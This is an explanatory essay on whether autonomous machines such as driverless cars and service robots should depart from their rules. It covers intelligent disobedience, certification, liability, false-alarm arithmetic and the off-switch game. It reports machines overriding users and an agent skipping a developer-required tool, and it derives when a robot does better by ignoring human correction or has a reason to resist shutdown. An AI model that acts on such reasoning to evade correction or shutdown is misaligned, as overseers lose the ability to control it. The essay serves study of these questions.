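# Should an autonomous machine depart from its script? Autonomy and predictability in safety-critical systems

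## What it means for a machine to follow or break a script

Engineers call driverless cars, hospital delivery robots and robotic guides for blind people safety-critical because a failure could kill people or do serious damage. Designers can bind such a machine to fixed rules, so that people know what it will do, or give it some room to set a rule aside when following it would hurt someone. Both choices can be defended on safety grounds. Nobody can write rules for every situation, but a machine allowed to set rules aside might do so at the wrong moment and surprise the people around it. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including rebel agents, machine non-compliance and intelligent disobedience.

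### A stopped truck and a solid line

A driverless car on a two-lane road with a solid centre line comes up behind a broken-down truck that blocks its lane. The oncoming lane is empty as far as the car's sensors reach. The car can wait until somebody tows the truck away, or it can cross the line and drive round.

The *script* is all the rules, limits and instructions that should govern the car, whether they come as code, traffic law or a passenger's command. A *departure* is a deliberate act against part of the script. An act is deliberate here if the software contains the rule in some form and selects an action that breaks it, whether or not the software has a mind.

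Whether driving round the truck is a departure depends on what the script contains. British rules generally forbid drivers to cross double white centre lines, but *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) lists exceptions, including one that lets a driver cross to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. A car that passes the truck under that exception is following its script, but it would be departing from it if the law granted no exception. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), an attempt to write traffic rules as formal logic, likewise distinguishes an ambulance that crosses a red light, which has a permission that mitigates the violation, from an ordinary car, whose violation is punishable.

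Even under the British exception, "safe" has no numerical definition, so a person or machine has to estimate how fast an oncoming car might appear. This takes *judgement*, which means choosing an action by weighing its likely consequences in the situation when no fixed rule settles the choice. A machine may therefore need judgement to follow its script as well as to leave it. Some designers reduce this need with a *rulebook*, a set of driving rules ranked by priority. When rules conflict, a planner such as the one in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) relaxes the lower-ranked rule.

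SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for the car. The hardware and software that do all of the driving within stated conditions form the *automated driving system*. Those conditions are its *operational design domain*, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a driverless car cannot safely go on because a part has failed or conditions have moved outside the domain, it must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. The car can park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on or simply halt in the lane.

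Neither term describes a departure from the script. SAE International allows a system to run briefly outside its domain while it brings the car to a stop, so the script covers that too. The broken-down truck need not trigger a minimal risk condition either. In one of the standard's examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks and contacts a person at a remote site, who supplies a new path that the car then drives itself.

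### Refusals, broken rules and faults

People say that a machine "broke the script" when it refuses a person's instruction, breaks a general rule such as a speed limit, or malfunctions. These are different events, and an argument for allowing one may not justify the others.

A machine that refuses an order may be strictly following a rule. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn, pointing out that the street is empty and no camera is watching. The taxi refuses, obeying the traffic code rather than the passenger. *R-HTN* (2026) presents planning software that works in a similar way. When a user's command would violate one of the agent's standing directives, the agent changes the plan to avoid the violation while still trying to achieve what the user wanted. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial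 Intelligent Disobedience*, describes the reverse case, in which a car breaks a general rule, the speed limit, because a passenger is having a medical crisis, very likely with that passenger's approval. A requirement that machines obey must therefore specify whom or what they should obey, since the taxi cannot obey both its passenger and the law.

*Intelligent disobedience* is narrower than refusal. It means refusing or overriding a person's instruction to prevent harm. For example, trainers teach guide dogs to stay put if a vehicle is coming, even when told to go forward. Many refusals have nothing to do with harm. Slavkovik and colleagues' examples include a robot with an empty battery and a cleaning robot that leaves a spill alone because the schedule gives that floor to another robot.

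*Human override* is a person's power to make the machine act against its refusal or choice. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal that protects only the user, on condition that the user accepts liability. They would not allow an override of a refusal that protects other people, such as workers standing near an industrial robot, who have not consented to the risk. Their guide-robot example fits this rule badly, because they would give the operator no choice even though the person in danger is the one giving the order. Perhaps the user's knowledge of the risk also matters, since a surgeon who overrules a cautious robot knows the risk, while a blind pedestrian cannot see the driver running the red light.

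A malfunction involves no choice. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. Mirsky uses the term "perceived disobedience" when a factory arm stops its routine because of a faulty motor, and notes that a machine that misinterprets an order can also look rebellious. A machine can also break a rule without malfunctioning or departing from its script. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* found that a BMW's lane-change function would have taken the car across a double solid centre line on a four-lane country road. The function did not distinguish double centre lines from other markings, so the rule played no part in what it did. To an oncoming driver, the BMW would look the same as a car that had taken the rule into account and overridden it.

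The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. In robotics it has long described systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. SAE International rejects the word for cars because in law autonomy means self-governance, whereas driving systems run on algorithms and "obey the commands of users". Engineers made the same complaint in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022). Yet SAE's own standard treats a brief refusal to prevent harm as ordinary design. If a person asks for the wheel while the system is taking a tight curve, or while the car is in a fast convoy with small gaps, the system may delay the handover until it is safe.

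### Two meanings of "expected"

The question "Do you expect the car to cross the line?" can be about what the car will do or what it ought to do. Someone who has watched the same model pass twenty stopped trucks may predict that it will cross. Someone else may hold that it ought or ought not to cross, whatever it usually does.

SAE International uses "expected" to mean required rather than predicted. It assigns roles by what the design requires of a person, whether or not the person does it. A user who must be ready to take over still has that role after falling asleep in the driver's seat, even if everyone predicted that some users would doze off. In a comment analysed in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), a member of the public complained that driverless cars fail both kinds of expectation, describing them as "erratic, unpredictable,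 and at times in violation of traffic laws". These are separate complaints, because a car that ran every stop sign would be predictable in that respect and still break the law.

### Can a programmed machine disobey?

One objection is that a machine cannot disobey, because it does what its program makes it do. If the car crosses the line, it is obeying the developer who wrote the exception that let it cross. Mirsky cites a 2023 talk by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz for this view. She replies that disobedience concerns the machine's relationship with its user, not its developer, so a machine that refuses a user's order disobeys, however the refusal got into its code.

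Aha and Coman (2017) define rebellion as always being against a particular party, such as a commander, an operator or a teammate. This definition alone is too broad, because a door that stays shut without the right badge also doesn't do what a person wants. Slavkovik and colleagues add the condition that the machine must be able to reason about a command and separate those to follow from those to reject, whereas a door only reacts.

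Mirsky's reply is also strongest when the order comes from a user. At the upper end of her scale of disobedience, the machine breaks standing limits instead of a user's order, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. If the developers wrote that exception, the robot obeys them and disobeys whoever set the boundary. For the speeding car, that is the legislature. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses a related difficulty, the "moral proxy problem". An artificial agent may stand in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators behind it, and the two views lead to different advice on how much risk it should take.

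Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, create problems for both the objection and the reply. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses agents built on language models, which are programs that carry out tasks by generating text and calling software tools. A developer may instruct such an agent to use a calculator tool for all arithmetic, but the agent may do a sum in its own text instead. No developer wrote that exception, so the objection's premise does not hold. Mirsky replied that the developer is not the one being disobeyed, but here the agent disobeys the developer's instruction.

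It is also hard to tell whether the skipped step is a departure or a fault. The paper conjectures that the agent may in effect be treating the call as unnecessary and saving time. When the sum is right, the behaviour can look like a feature. The paper adds that developers lack clear means to control how an agent balances finishing the task against following procedure, and in the calculator case nobody set a threshold for departing from it. This is a problem for Mirsky, who wants human designers to keep "ultimate control", including over the thresholds at which a machine acts on its own.

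Slavkovik and colleagues sketch an intermediate approach called learnt non-compliance. The machine picks some commands at random and applies checks that people have written for safety, conflict with norms and efficiency. It then extracts patterns that it uses to decide which later commands to check.

Finally, a definition can have a good outcome built into it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes rebel agents as systems that deliberately deviate from a user's goals when doing so leads to safer or otherwise better outcomes. Under that description, a rebellion that ends badly doesn't count as one, so it is left out of the evidence. The term "departure" applies whatever the outcome, so the car that crosses the line and meets a motorcycle has departed from its script just as much as the one that gets past.

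### Predictable in what, and to whom?

*Predictability of behaviour* is how well someone can predict a machine's actions. *Predictability of outcome* is how well someone can predict the result, whatever actions the machine takes. The two can differ widely, as in Mirsky's factory arm, which has no sensors and repeats one sequence of motions. Anyone can predict what it will do next, but if a part is missing or out of line, the arm keeps going and no one can predict the state of the finished product. By contrast, the handler of a well-trained guide dog cannot predict at which kerb it will refuse to cross, but can be fairly confident of reaching the far side unhurt.

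Some engineers have designed for the outcome directly. Ertle, Voos and Söffker, in *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach*, give a robot general principles about danger and let it compute risk as it works:

Risk = severity of the accident × probability of the accident

Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst case. One principle is that plastic near a heat source is hazardous. The engineers assume that a plastic object touching a hot stove melts and gives off toxic vapour, that it is safe 50 centimetres away, and that risk falls linearly between those points, so at 25 centimetres it is half the maximum. The robot may choose only plans that keep risk below an accepted level. If the robot recognises the bowl and the stove, a person in the kitchen can predict that the bowl will not end up on the stove, but not which path the robot will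 take. The robot is sometimes needlessly cautious, because it keeps plastic away from heat even in harmless cases unless someone has entered the exception.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Designers know the most, but Ertle and colleagues consider it nearly impossible even for them to anticipate, at design time, every interaction between a robot and its surroundings.

Users have less information than engineers for predicting what a machine will do. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that refuses to let its owner drive at night, because too many accidents have happened when human drivers took over after dark. They classify this as "predictably non-compliant", but while an engineer with the accident log could predict the refusal, an owner who reaches for the wheel one evening would not expect it.

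Bystanders can't see the car's code or the command it was given, so they go by its indicators, its position and the rules of the road. One comment in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* complains of cars that "signal one direction then proceed in another". Comments like this come from people with a grievance and don't indicate how often it happens, but they show what bystanders rely on. The driver approaching the broken-down truck from the other side needs to know whether the car will pull out in the next three seconds, not the reasoning behind the manoeuvre.

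### The autonomy-safety paradox

Service robots combine these difficulties because they work among people who have no training with them. *The Autonomy-Safety-Paradox of Service Robotics in Europe and Japan* (2016), by Hironori Matsuzaki and Gesa Lindemann, describes the problem. To be useful in the changing surroundings of a home or street, a robot has to monitor itself and improve its behaviour from experience. Matsuzaki and Lindemann argue that the more of this freedom it has, the greater the risk of accidents and the harder it is to establish who is responsible for the damage. Yet designers who emphasise safety limit the independence that makes the robot useful.

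Their comparison between Europe and Japan assumes that accident risk grows with autonomy. Ertle and colleagues explain why this is plausible. A cage makes a factory robot safe by preventing all contact with people. A service robot may have to touch people to do its job, and it can also do harm without touching anyone, for instance by deciding to deliver a medicine. Learning makes responsibility harder to assign, because if a care robot has picked up a bad habit in its owner's home, the maker can blame the home and the owner can blame the maker.

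In a talk on the same subject, Matsuzaki described a Japanese approach that plays down the idea of the robot as an independent being and models its dealings with people on human relationships. Beginners should be able to grasp intuitively how the robot works and use it from the first day. His data suggested that people in Japan regard a sense of *kūki*, the social atmosphere of a situation, as a precondition for such a robot. The approach aims to make the robot predictable to its user, but responding to *kūki* could make it less so, because the user has to keep track of one more thing that affects its behavior.

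Slavkovik and colleagues describe a "safety paradox": a truly safe machine must sometimes refuse instructions, because people make mistakes, mean harm or do not understand the situation. This seems to contradict the claim that more freedom makes a machine less safe, but both claims can hold because they concern different freedoms. Permission to refuse mostly adds one option, not acting, whereas a robot that learns from experience may come to do things that nobody listed. Not acting can also be dangerous. For example, a car that waits in a live lane behind a broken-down truck is one more obstacle for the next driver to hit.

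## Arguments for and against predictability as a form of safety

Defenders of fixed behaviour can accept that a script is sometimes wrong. They argue that when people know in advance how a machine will behave, they can test it before relying on it, plan their own movements around it, work out who was at fault when it hurts someone, and limit the damage.

### Testing and certification

The argument from certification is that an inspector can check fixed behaviour before anyone depends on it, and that the machine will behave the same way in use as it did in the test. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how certifiers approve tools for use within set parameters and under proper care. People in responsible jobs, such as surgeons, take examinations instead, sometimes throughout their careers, to show that they have the understanding and skill the work needs. A machine that follows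 a script is more like a tool, while one that uses judgement is more like a surgeon. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says that software agents running predefined workflows may need very little oversight, while those that act independently may need stricter checks and monitoring.

Counting accidents is a poor substitute for checking the machine beforehand. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To confirm that rate from road data with 95% confidence, a company would have to run unverified cars for about 3 million hours, even if they never crashed. That is equivalent to 100 cars driving continuously for nearly three and a half years. Engineers therefore usually break such a requirement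 down into reliability targets for the sensors, brakes and control system. Leahy and colleagues expect this method to need changes for machines that work out their actions as they go.

The second premise is the weaker one. Leahy and colleagues call a machine "automated" only if its surroundings are controlled strictly enough for engineers to predict everything it does, as with robots in an assembly plant. A driverless car with a fixed script still meets loose dogs and flooded roads. No test programme can cover every combination of such events, so a certificate for the car's code covers only the situations that the testers thought of.

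Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, would certify judgement as well. They divide a machine's control into three layers. The reactions layer handles moment-to-moment control, like an autopilot. The rules layer applies written rules, like the rules of the air. The principles layer takes over when no regulation fits or when the machine has to consider breaking one. Pilots call the equivalent human skill airmanship. Regulators would decide what to test by looking at how they license people who do the same job. Simulations could test the machine's physical skills. Inspectors would test its knowledge by running scenarios in which it has to use that knowledge, because software could pass a written exam by memorising answers it cannot apply. They could also verify its priorities directly if the software represents them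 explicitly.

Passing a test may prove less about a machine than about a person. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that testers of driving software often concentrate on the most critical situations because they assume the software is rational. Presumably they think that a driver who copes with a car cutting in will also cope with an empty road. The paper cites simulations in which AI driving agents did not behave rationally, so passing the hard cases doesn't guarantee passing the easy ones. Fixed rules have an advantage here because an inspector can read them rather than infer them from a sample of tests.

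### Coordination with other people

Pedestrians and drivers choose their movements partly by predicting what others will do, and wrong predictions cause collisions. If a machine sometimes leaves its script, the people near it will predict it less well. The economist Langlois (2019) describes the general idea with a measure of disorder called entropy. Two people each choose among three actions, which gives nine possible combinations. If *f*ᵢⱼ is how often one person takes action *i* while the other takes action *j*, the entropy is:

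H = −Σ *f*ᵢⱼ log *f*ᵢⱼ

H is highest when all nine combinations are equally common, at about 3.17 bits with a base-2 logarithm. It is zero when the two always end up in the same combination, so that an observer can predict them perfectly. Langlois defines a social institution as a mechanism that reduces entropy. Driving on one agreed side of the road would be an example.

However, H is also zero if the two people collide every time. Regular behaviour helps only when everyone has settled on a good combination, and their habits may differ from the written rules. If every human driver on a street passes a stopped truck by crossing the line, a car that obeys the line and waits will surprise people. Scripts also have to be compatible. Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed its collision-avoidance system while the other followed the air traffic controller.

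In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a related argument about people who are subject to a system's decisions. Judges follow past precedent whenever possible (*stare decisis*). This helps people write contracts, because they need to know how courts will enforce them, though binding the future to the past may seem odd to an engineer whose methods keep improving. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the legal system's job is mainly to provide a predictable environment in which citizens can optimise their own lives, rather than to optimise society. They want algorithms that take over social functions, such as deciding who gets a mortgage, to be predictable too.

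A pedestrian who has to plan around thousands of driverless cars is in a similar position, although the cars don't govern anyone. The comparison with courts also leaves some room for departures, since courts sometimes overrule a precedent. But courts publish their reasons, so the next person can adjust, while someone who watches a car cross a solid line gets no explanation.

### Rules and standards

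Legal theorists have compared fixed instructions with judgement by contrasting rules with standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires, such as a 30 mph limit, before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires, such as driving with due care, when it applies the standard afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Lawmakers work out what a rule should require once, but under a standard each driver has to work it out, and a court may have to do so again. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often. A standard can cost less for a rare situation, because nobody has to write a rule for an event that may never happen.

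This supports something like the layers that Fisher and colleagues propose, with rules for traffic lights and principles for unusual cases. But Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, since a rule can have twenty exceptions and a standard can be crude. People complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, but this may only mean that the rule is too simple. If "never cross a solid line" is too blunt for a driverless car, a more detailed script might fix the problem without giving the machine any new freedom.

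Driving software also turns standards into rules. A human driver can keep a "reasonable" distance without putting a number on it, but a developer who writes the function by hand has to choose the number before the car leaves the factory. Because the public usually can't see that number, other road users have neither a published rule to rely on nor a person judging the situation as it happens.

### Blame

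The argument from accountability is that someone should answer for harm, and that investigators can find that person more easily if they can compare what the machine did with a written script. They look at whoever built or maintained the machine if it broke the script by mistake, and at whoever wrote the script if the machine followed it and somebody died. If the machine was free to use judgement, they have nothing so definite to compare its behaviour with.

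Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, shows that several parties could be blamed when an autonomous machine causes harm. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Blame could fall on Uber, the maker of the AI system or the safety driver, who according to the police had most likely been watching a streaming video. The security specialist Schneier argues in *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* that the law works mainly by punishing offenders afterwards, which deters others, but fines and prison sentences don't deter machines. He mentions an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin every week on random goods from an anonymous online market, including ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport.

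Yet courts routinely blame human drivers without being able to predict their behaviour. They ask whether the driver took enough care. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose extending this test to machines through a legal fiction, the "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would have taken in similar circumstances. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) argue that a statute creating this category would also avoid disputes over whether driving software counts as equipment or as a driver. The law would still have to name the company that pays damages, since a legal fiction can't. Naming a company would also partly answer Schneier, because fines can influence the company even if they don't influence its cars.

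A script can make blame harder to assign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that bureaucrats often hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one person is at fault. If a committee wrote the script, a supplier coded it and a regulator approved it, each can blame the others. Investigators may need a record of the machine's reasons more than they need fixed behaviour. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because its stored speed limit is wrong with one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A log that distinguished these cases would help a court whether or not the designers let the machine depart from its script.

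### Keeping errors small

Scripts can also limit how much goes wrong. A machine limited to listed actions can cause only the accidents those actions make possible, and engineers can study each of those accidents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe how nuclear reactor designers imagine specific events, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and build the reactor so that none of them becomes a catastrophe.

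A toaster shows the limits of relying on predictability for safety. It is designed for bread, so if someone puts a cloth in it, it heats the cloth in the same way, and the cloth may catch fire. A monitor, a program that checks whether a machine still meets its requirements, doesn't fully solve the problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The monitor can detect this, but it cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Unless the designers have already written that choice into the script, the machine has to make it.

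### Missing rules and conflicting rules

The main argument against relying on a script is that the people who write it cannot foresee every situation, and in some of the situations they miss, following the script will hurt someone. Leahy and colleagues call these situations "unknown unknowns" and point out that designers cannot model what they don't know about.

Much of what regulators expect from people is also unwritten. Fisher and colleagues note that no requirement tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Software would need that knowledge built in. They also mention a real case in which an exploding engine set off a series of seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. A machine may also satisfy an incomplete specification in an unwanted way. An automated air traffic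 controller tasked only with keeping the airspace free of conflicts could succeed by grounding every aircraft.

Some critics attack what they call "regulo-solutionism", the belief that the answer to a social or technical problem is always more rules. For machines, this means that governments pass regulations and companies build them in as guardrails. The critics object that regulation comes too late, applies too locally and is too hard to enforce. They also argue that for any rule, there may come a time when it is better to disobey it. Their best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders on 26 September 1983, when a warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and may have prevented a nuclear war.

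The complaint that rules come too late is fair, since legislators often learn about a hazard from the accidents it causes. Other parts of the case fit machines badly. The critics also value disobedience as self-expression, as when a teenager breaks the school uniform rules, but cars are not designed to express themselves. And a rule that programmers can state exactly is easier to enforce inside a machine than among citizens. Petrov's example shows that disobedience was right at least once, but he was a person correcting a machine's false alarm. A designer also needs to know whether a machine permitted to disobey would recognise such a situation, and how often it would disobey when it shouldn't.

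Rules can also conflict. Fisher and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash and has orders to stay out of an uninhabited geofenced area, which is marked off by an electronic boundary. If the aircraft obeys, it will come down on a populated area. The only choice they consider acceptable is to tell air traffic control and cross the boundary. Designers who foresee the conflict can rank the two rules in a rulebook beforehand, so that the crossing is part of the script and air traffic control can expect it.

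But people first have to agree on the ranking. Fisher and colleagues report that, when they wrote, German law did not let drivers exceed speed limits even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. In Mirsky's example, a car speeds because its passenger is having a medical crisis. In Germany, the speed limit would therefore rank above the passenger's emergency, which might not be the order she wants.

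### Predictable dangers and predictable targets

A machine can be predictable and still be unsafe. According to the preliminary accident report that Chesterman cites, the software in the Uber that hit Herzberg determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the software was driving, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on the safety driver, whom the system was not designed to alert. The car's failure to brake was predictable to an engineer who knew about the setting, but not to Herzberg.

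People live safely beside some predictable dangers. Trains can't swerve and take a long time to stop, but people know where the tracks are and can keep off them. Predictability protects people who know what a machine will do and can get out of its way, which may not be true of a pedestrian halfway across a four-lane road.

Predictable behaviour also makes a machine easier to abuse. If a car always stops for anyone who steps in front of it, a thief can stop it too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an adversary who looks for a shape that, when placed next to a pistol in airline luggage, hides it from a weapons scanner. But machines that use judgement can be abused in a different way, because people can give them false reasons. A passenger in a hurry might fake a heart attack to make such a car speed, whereas a car with a fixed limiter wouldn't go any faster.

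### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

A machine whose every move was predictable might not be much use. A participant in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a scale for how predictable people find automated systems, questioned the point of a "too predictable" system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, to make this argument. Chess has far too many positions for its programmers to have stored a move for each one. If they had entered only moves they thought good, the program would have played no better than they did. So they gave up predicting its moves, but they had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

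Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that an AI acting across many unfamiliar situations would be like a chess program, in that its designers could not list the right behaviour and would have to specify it by its consequences, such as not harming people. This works only if the machine foresees consequences better than its designers do and aims at something they would approve of. Chess makes both conditions easy to meet because it has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning. On a street, unlike in chess, people's safety also depends on predicting the machine's next move. A car that reliably avoided collisions by swerving unexpectedly could still cause the drivers around it to hit each other.

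Another problem is how to prove that an unpredictable machine is safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but promises that the design is very safe. They doubt that a general intelligence could come with any other kind of guarantee. To tell a trustworthy promise from wishful thinking, they suggest verifying what the system is trying to do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* explains that this is hard because inspectors can check a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs, but need access to its internals to check its reasoning and values.

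### The cost of false alarms

The arguments so far leave open how good a machine's judgement must be before allowing it to depart from its script makes people safer. An invented example gives a rough answer. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars encounters some obstacle 1,000,000 times, and a departure is warranted in 100 of those encounters, or 1 in 10,000. The cars detect 90% of these 100 cases, but they also wrongly detect a reason to depart in 0.1% of the other 999,900.

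The cars therefore make 90 right departures and about 1,000 wrong ones, and miss 10 cases in which they should have departed. Only about one departure in twelve is right, even though the software classifies 99.9% of encounters correctly. Wrong departures outnumber right ones because ordinary encounters are so much more common. If *p* is the share of encounters that warrant a departure, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then departing reduces total harm only when:

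(harm a right departure prevents) ÷ (harm a wrong departure causes) > (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *d*)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 11.1. On average, a right departure has to prevent more than 11 times the harm that a wrong one causes. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Right departures | Wrong departures | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
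| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 0.11 |

Better detection helps much less. If the cars detected all 100 cases at the original false-alarm rate, the ratio would fall only from 11.1 to 10. Designers might even do better by making the cars depart less readily. If a car detected only half the cases but had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would make 50 right departures and 100 wrong ones, and the required ratio would fall to 2.

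The kind of departure matters too. Suppose a right departure prevents 100 units of harm and wrongly swerving into the oncoming lane causes 20 on average. The ratio is 5, which is too low. Over the million encounters, the cars prevent 9,000 units and cause 20,000. If they stop instead, and a needless stop causes only 1 unit, they cause 1,000 units and prevent 4,500, even if stopping prevents just half as much harm as swerving. On a fast motorway, however, a needless stop might cause 10 units through rear-end collisions. The cars would then cause 10,000 units, more than the 9,000 they would prevent even if stopping worked as well as swerving.

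The economist Ronald Heiner reached a similar condition for human behaviour in 1983. As Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* summarises it, an action belongs in someone's repertoire only if the expected gain from using it at the right time exceeds the expected loss from using it at the wrong time. People who often misread their situation do better with a small repertoire that leaves out actions useful only in rare conditions, so greater uncertainty makes their behaviour more predictable. On this view, part of the case for predictable machines is that they perceive their situation poorly, and that part should weaken as their false-alarm rate falls.

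### One flaw in every car

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but cars that run the same software share their mistakes. A fleet of 10,000 cars with 100 encounters each per day would have the example's million encounters in one day, while one driver at the same rate would need 27 years. If the false alarms have a common trigger, such as a reflective sign that the software mistakes for a person, every car that passes the sign may swerve.

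Identical software repeats a fault in every car, whether the fault is in a rule or in the software's judgement. The BMW lane-change function that ignored double centre lines, for example, would have had the same fault in every car that carried it. Variety among human drivers gives some protection against bad rules, because some will notice that a sign makes no sense and ignore it. Driverless cars with identical software, in identical conditions, will tend to all obey it or all ignore it. Allowing the cars to depart from their rules doesn't restore that variety, because their judgement is also identical.

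A faulty rule is usually easier to find and repair, because engineers can read it and search for the situations in which it applies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly imagine a bank whose software turns out to reject black applicants. If the software uses decision trees, an auditor may discover that it relies on addresses, but if it uses a complicated neural network, finding out why it rejects anyone may be nearly impossible.

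Learning after release adds a further risk. Schneier describes a possible military drone that rewrites its own software using what the whole fleet has learned, so one bad lesson could reach every drone. Leahy and colleagues want a learning system to assess how far its changes have undermined its original verification and to warn its users. It might also rerun its own tests, though they acknowledge that someone would then have to verify the part that does the testing.

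Shared flaws can also hurt the same people repeatedly. If the software misjudges how wheelchair users move, every car in the fleet endangers them, even if the fleet prevents more harm than it causes overall. Koopman and Widen therefore don't accept a lower average risk as sufficient evidence of safety. Their criteria also require developers to limit any transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups and to avoid negligent driving by the computer.

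## Mathematical models of obedience and refusal

The false-alarm calculation left out the person who gives the machine its orders or can stop it. That person also has information and makes mistakes, so the value of a departure depends partly on who is more likely to be right. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else does. They specify what the person and the machine each know and what each gains from every outcome, then derive the best strategy.

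### The off-switch game

A machine built to complete a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation, because it can't complete the task while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

The game has one human, one robot and one action the robot could take. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative. She knows this value but can't fully write it down, so the robot has only a probability estimate of it. The robot aims to get the best result for her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. If the robot is switched off, the result is worth zero.

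Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. It is 80% sure that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 5 to the owner. If she needs them, throwing them out is worth −10. Throwing them out at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, which is 2 more, because she stops the robot whenever she needs the papers.

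Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The human's choice is informative only because it depends on what the action is worth to her. If she chose at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

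People also press the wrong button. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the papers are, asking is worth 4 − 6*e*:

| Owner's error rate | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Once she errs more than a third of the time, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. In general, if *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good, *G* the benefit when it is and *B* the harm when it isn't:

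gain from asking = (1 − *p*) × *B* × (1 − *e*) − *p* × *G* × *e*

The first term is the harm the owner prevents, and the second is the benefit she blocks by mistake. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 98% sure that the papers are rubbish, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 4%. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to tolerate any error.

This makes overconfidence dangerous. Suppose the robot puts the probability at 98% when it should be 80%, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The robot throws the papers out without asking, which is worth 2 on average, while asking would have been worth 3.4.

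Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving picture of human error, in which people mostly get important decisions right. The probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is:

P(allow) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

When β is close to zero she is almost never wrong, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. At β = 5, the owner would needlessly save the rubbish 27% of the time but lose papers that she needs only 12% of the time, and asking would still gain about 0.7. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

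Δ = σ² × (average slope of P(allow)) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's value. A correction is any choice she makes that overrides the robot's best guess. The gain therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices follow her interests.

Their example of a person the machine should not defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible. The argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

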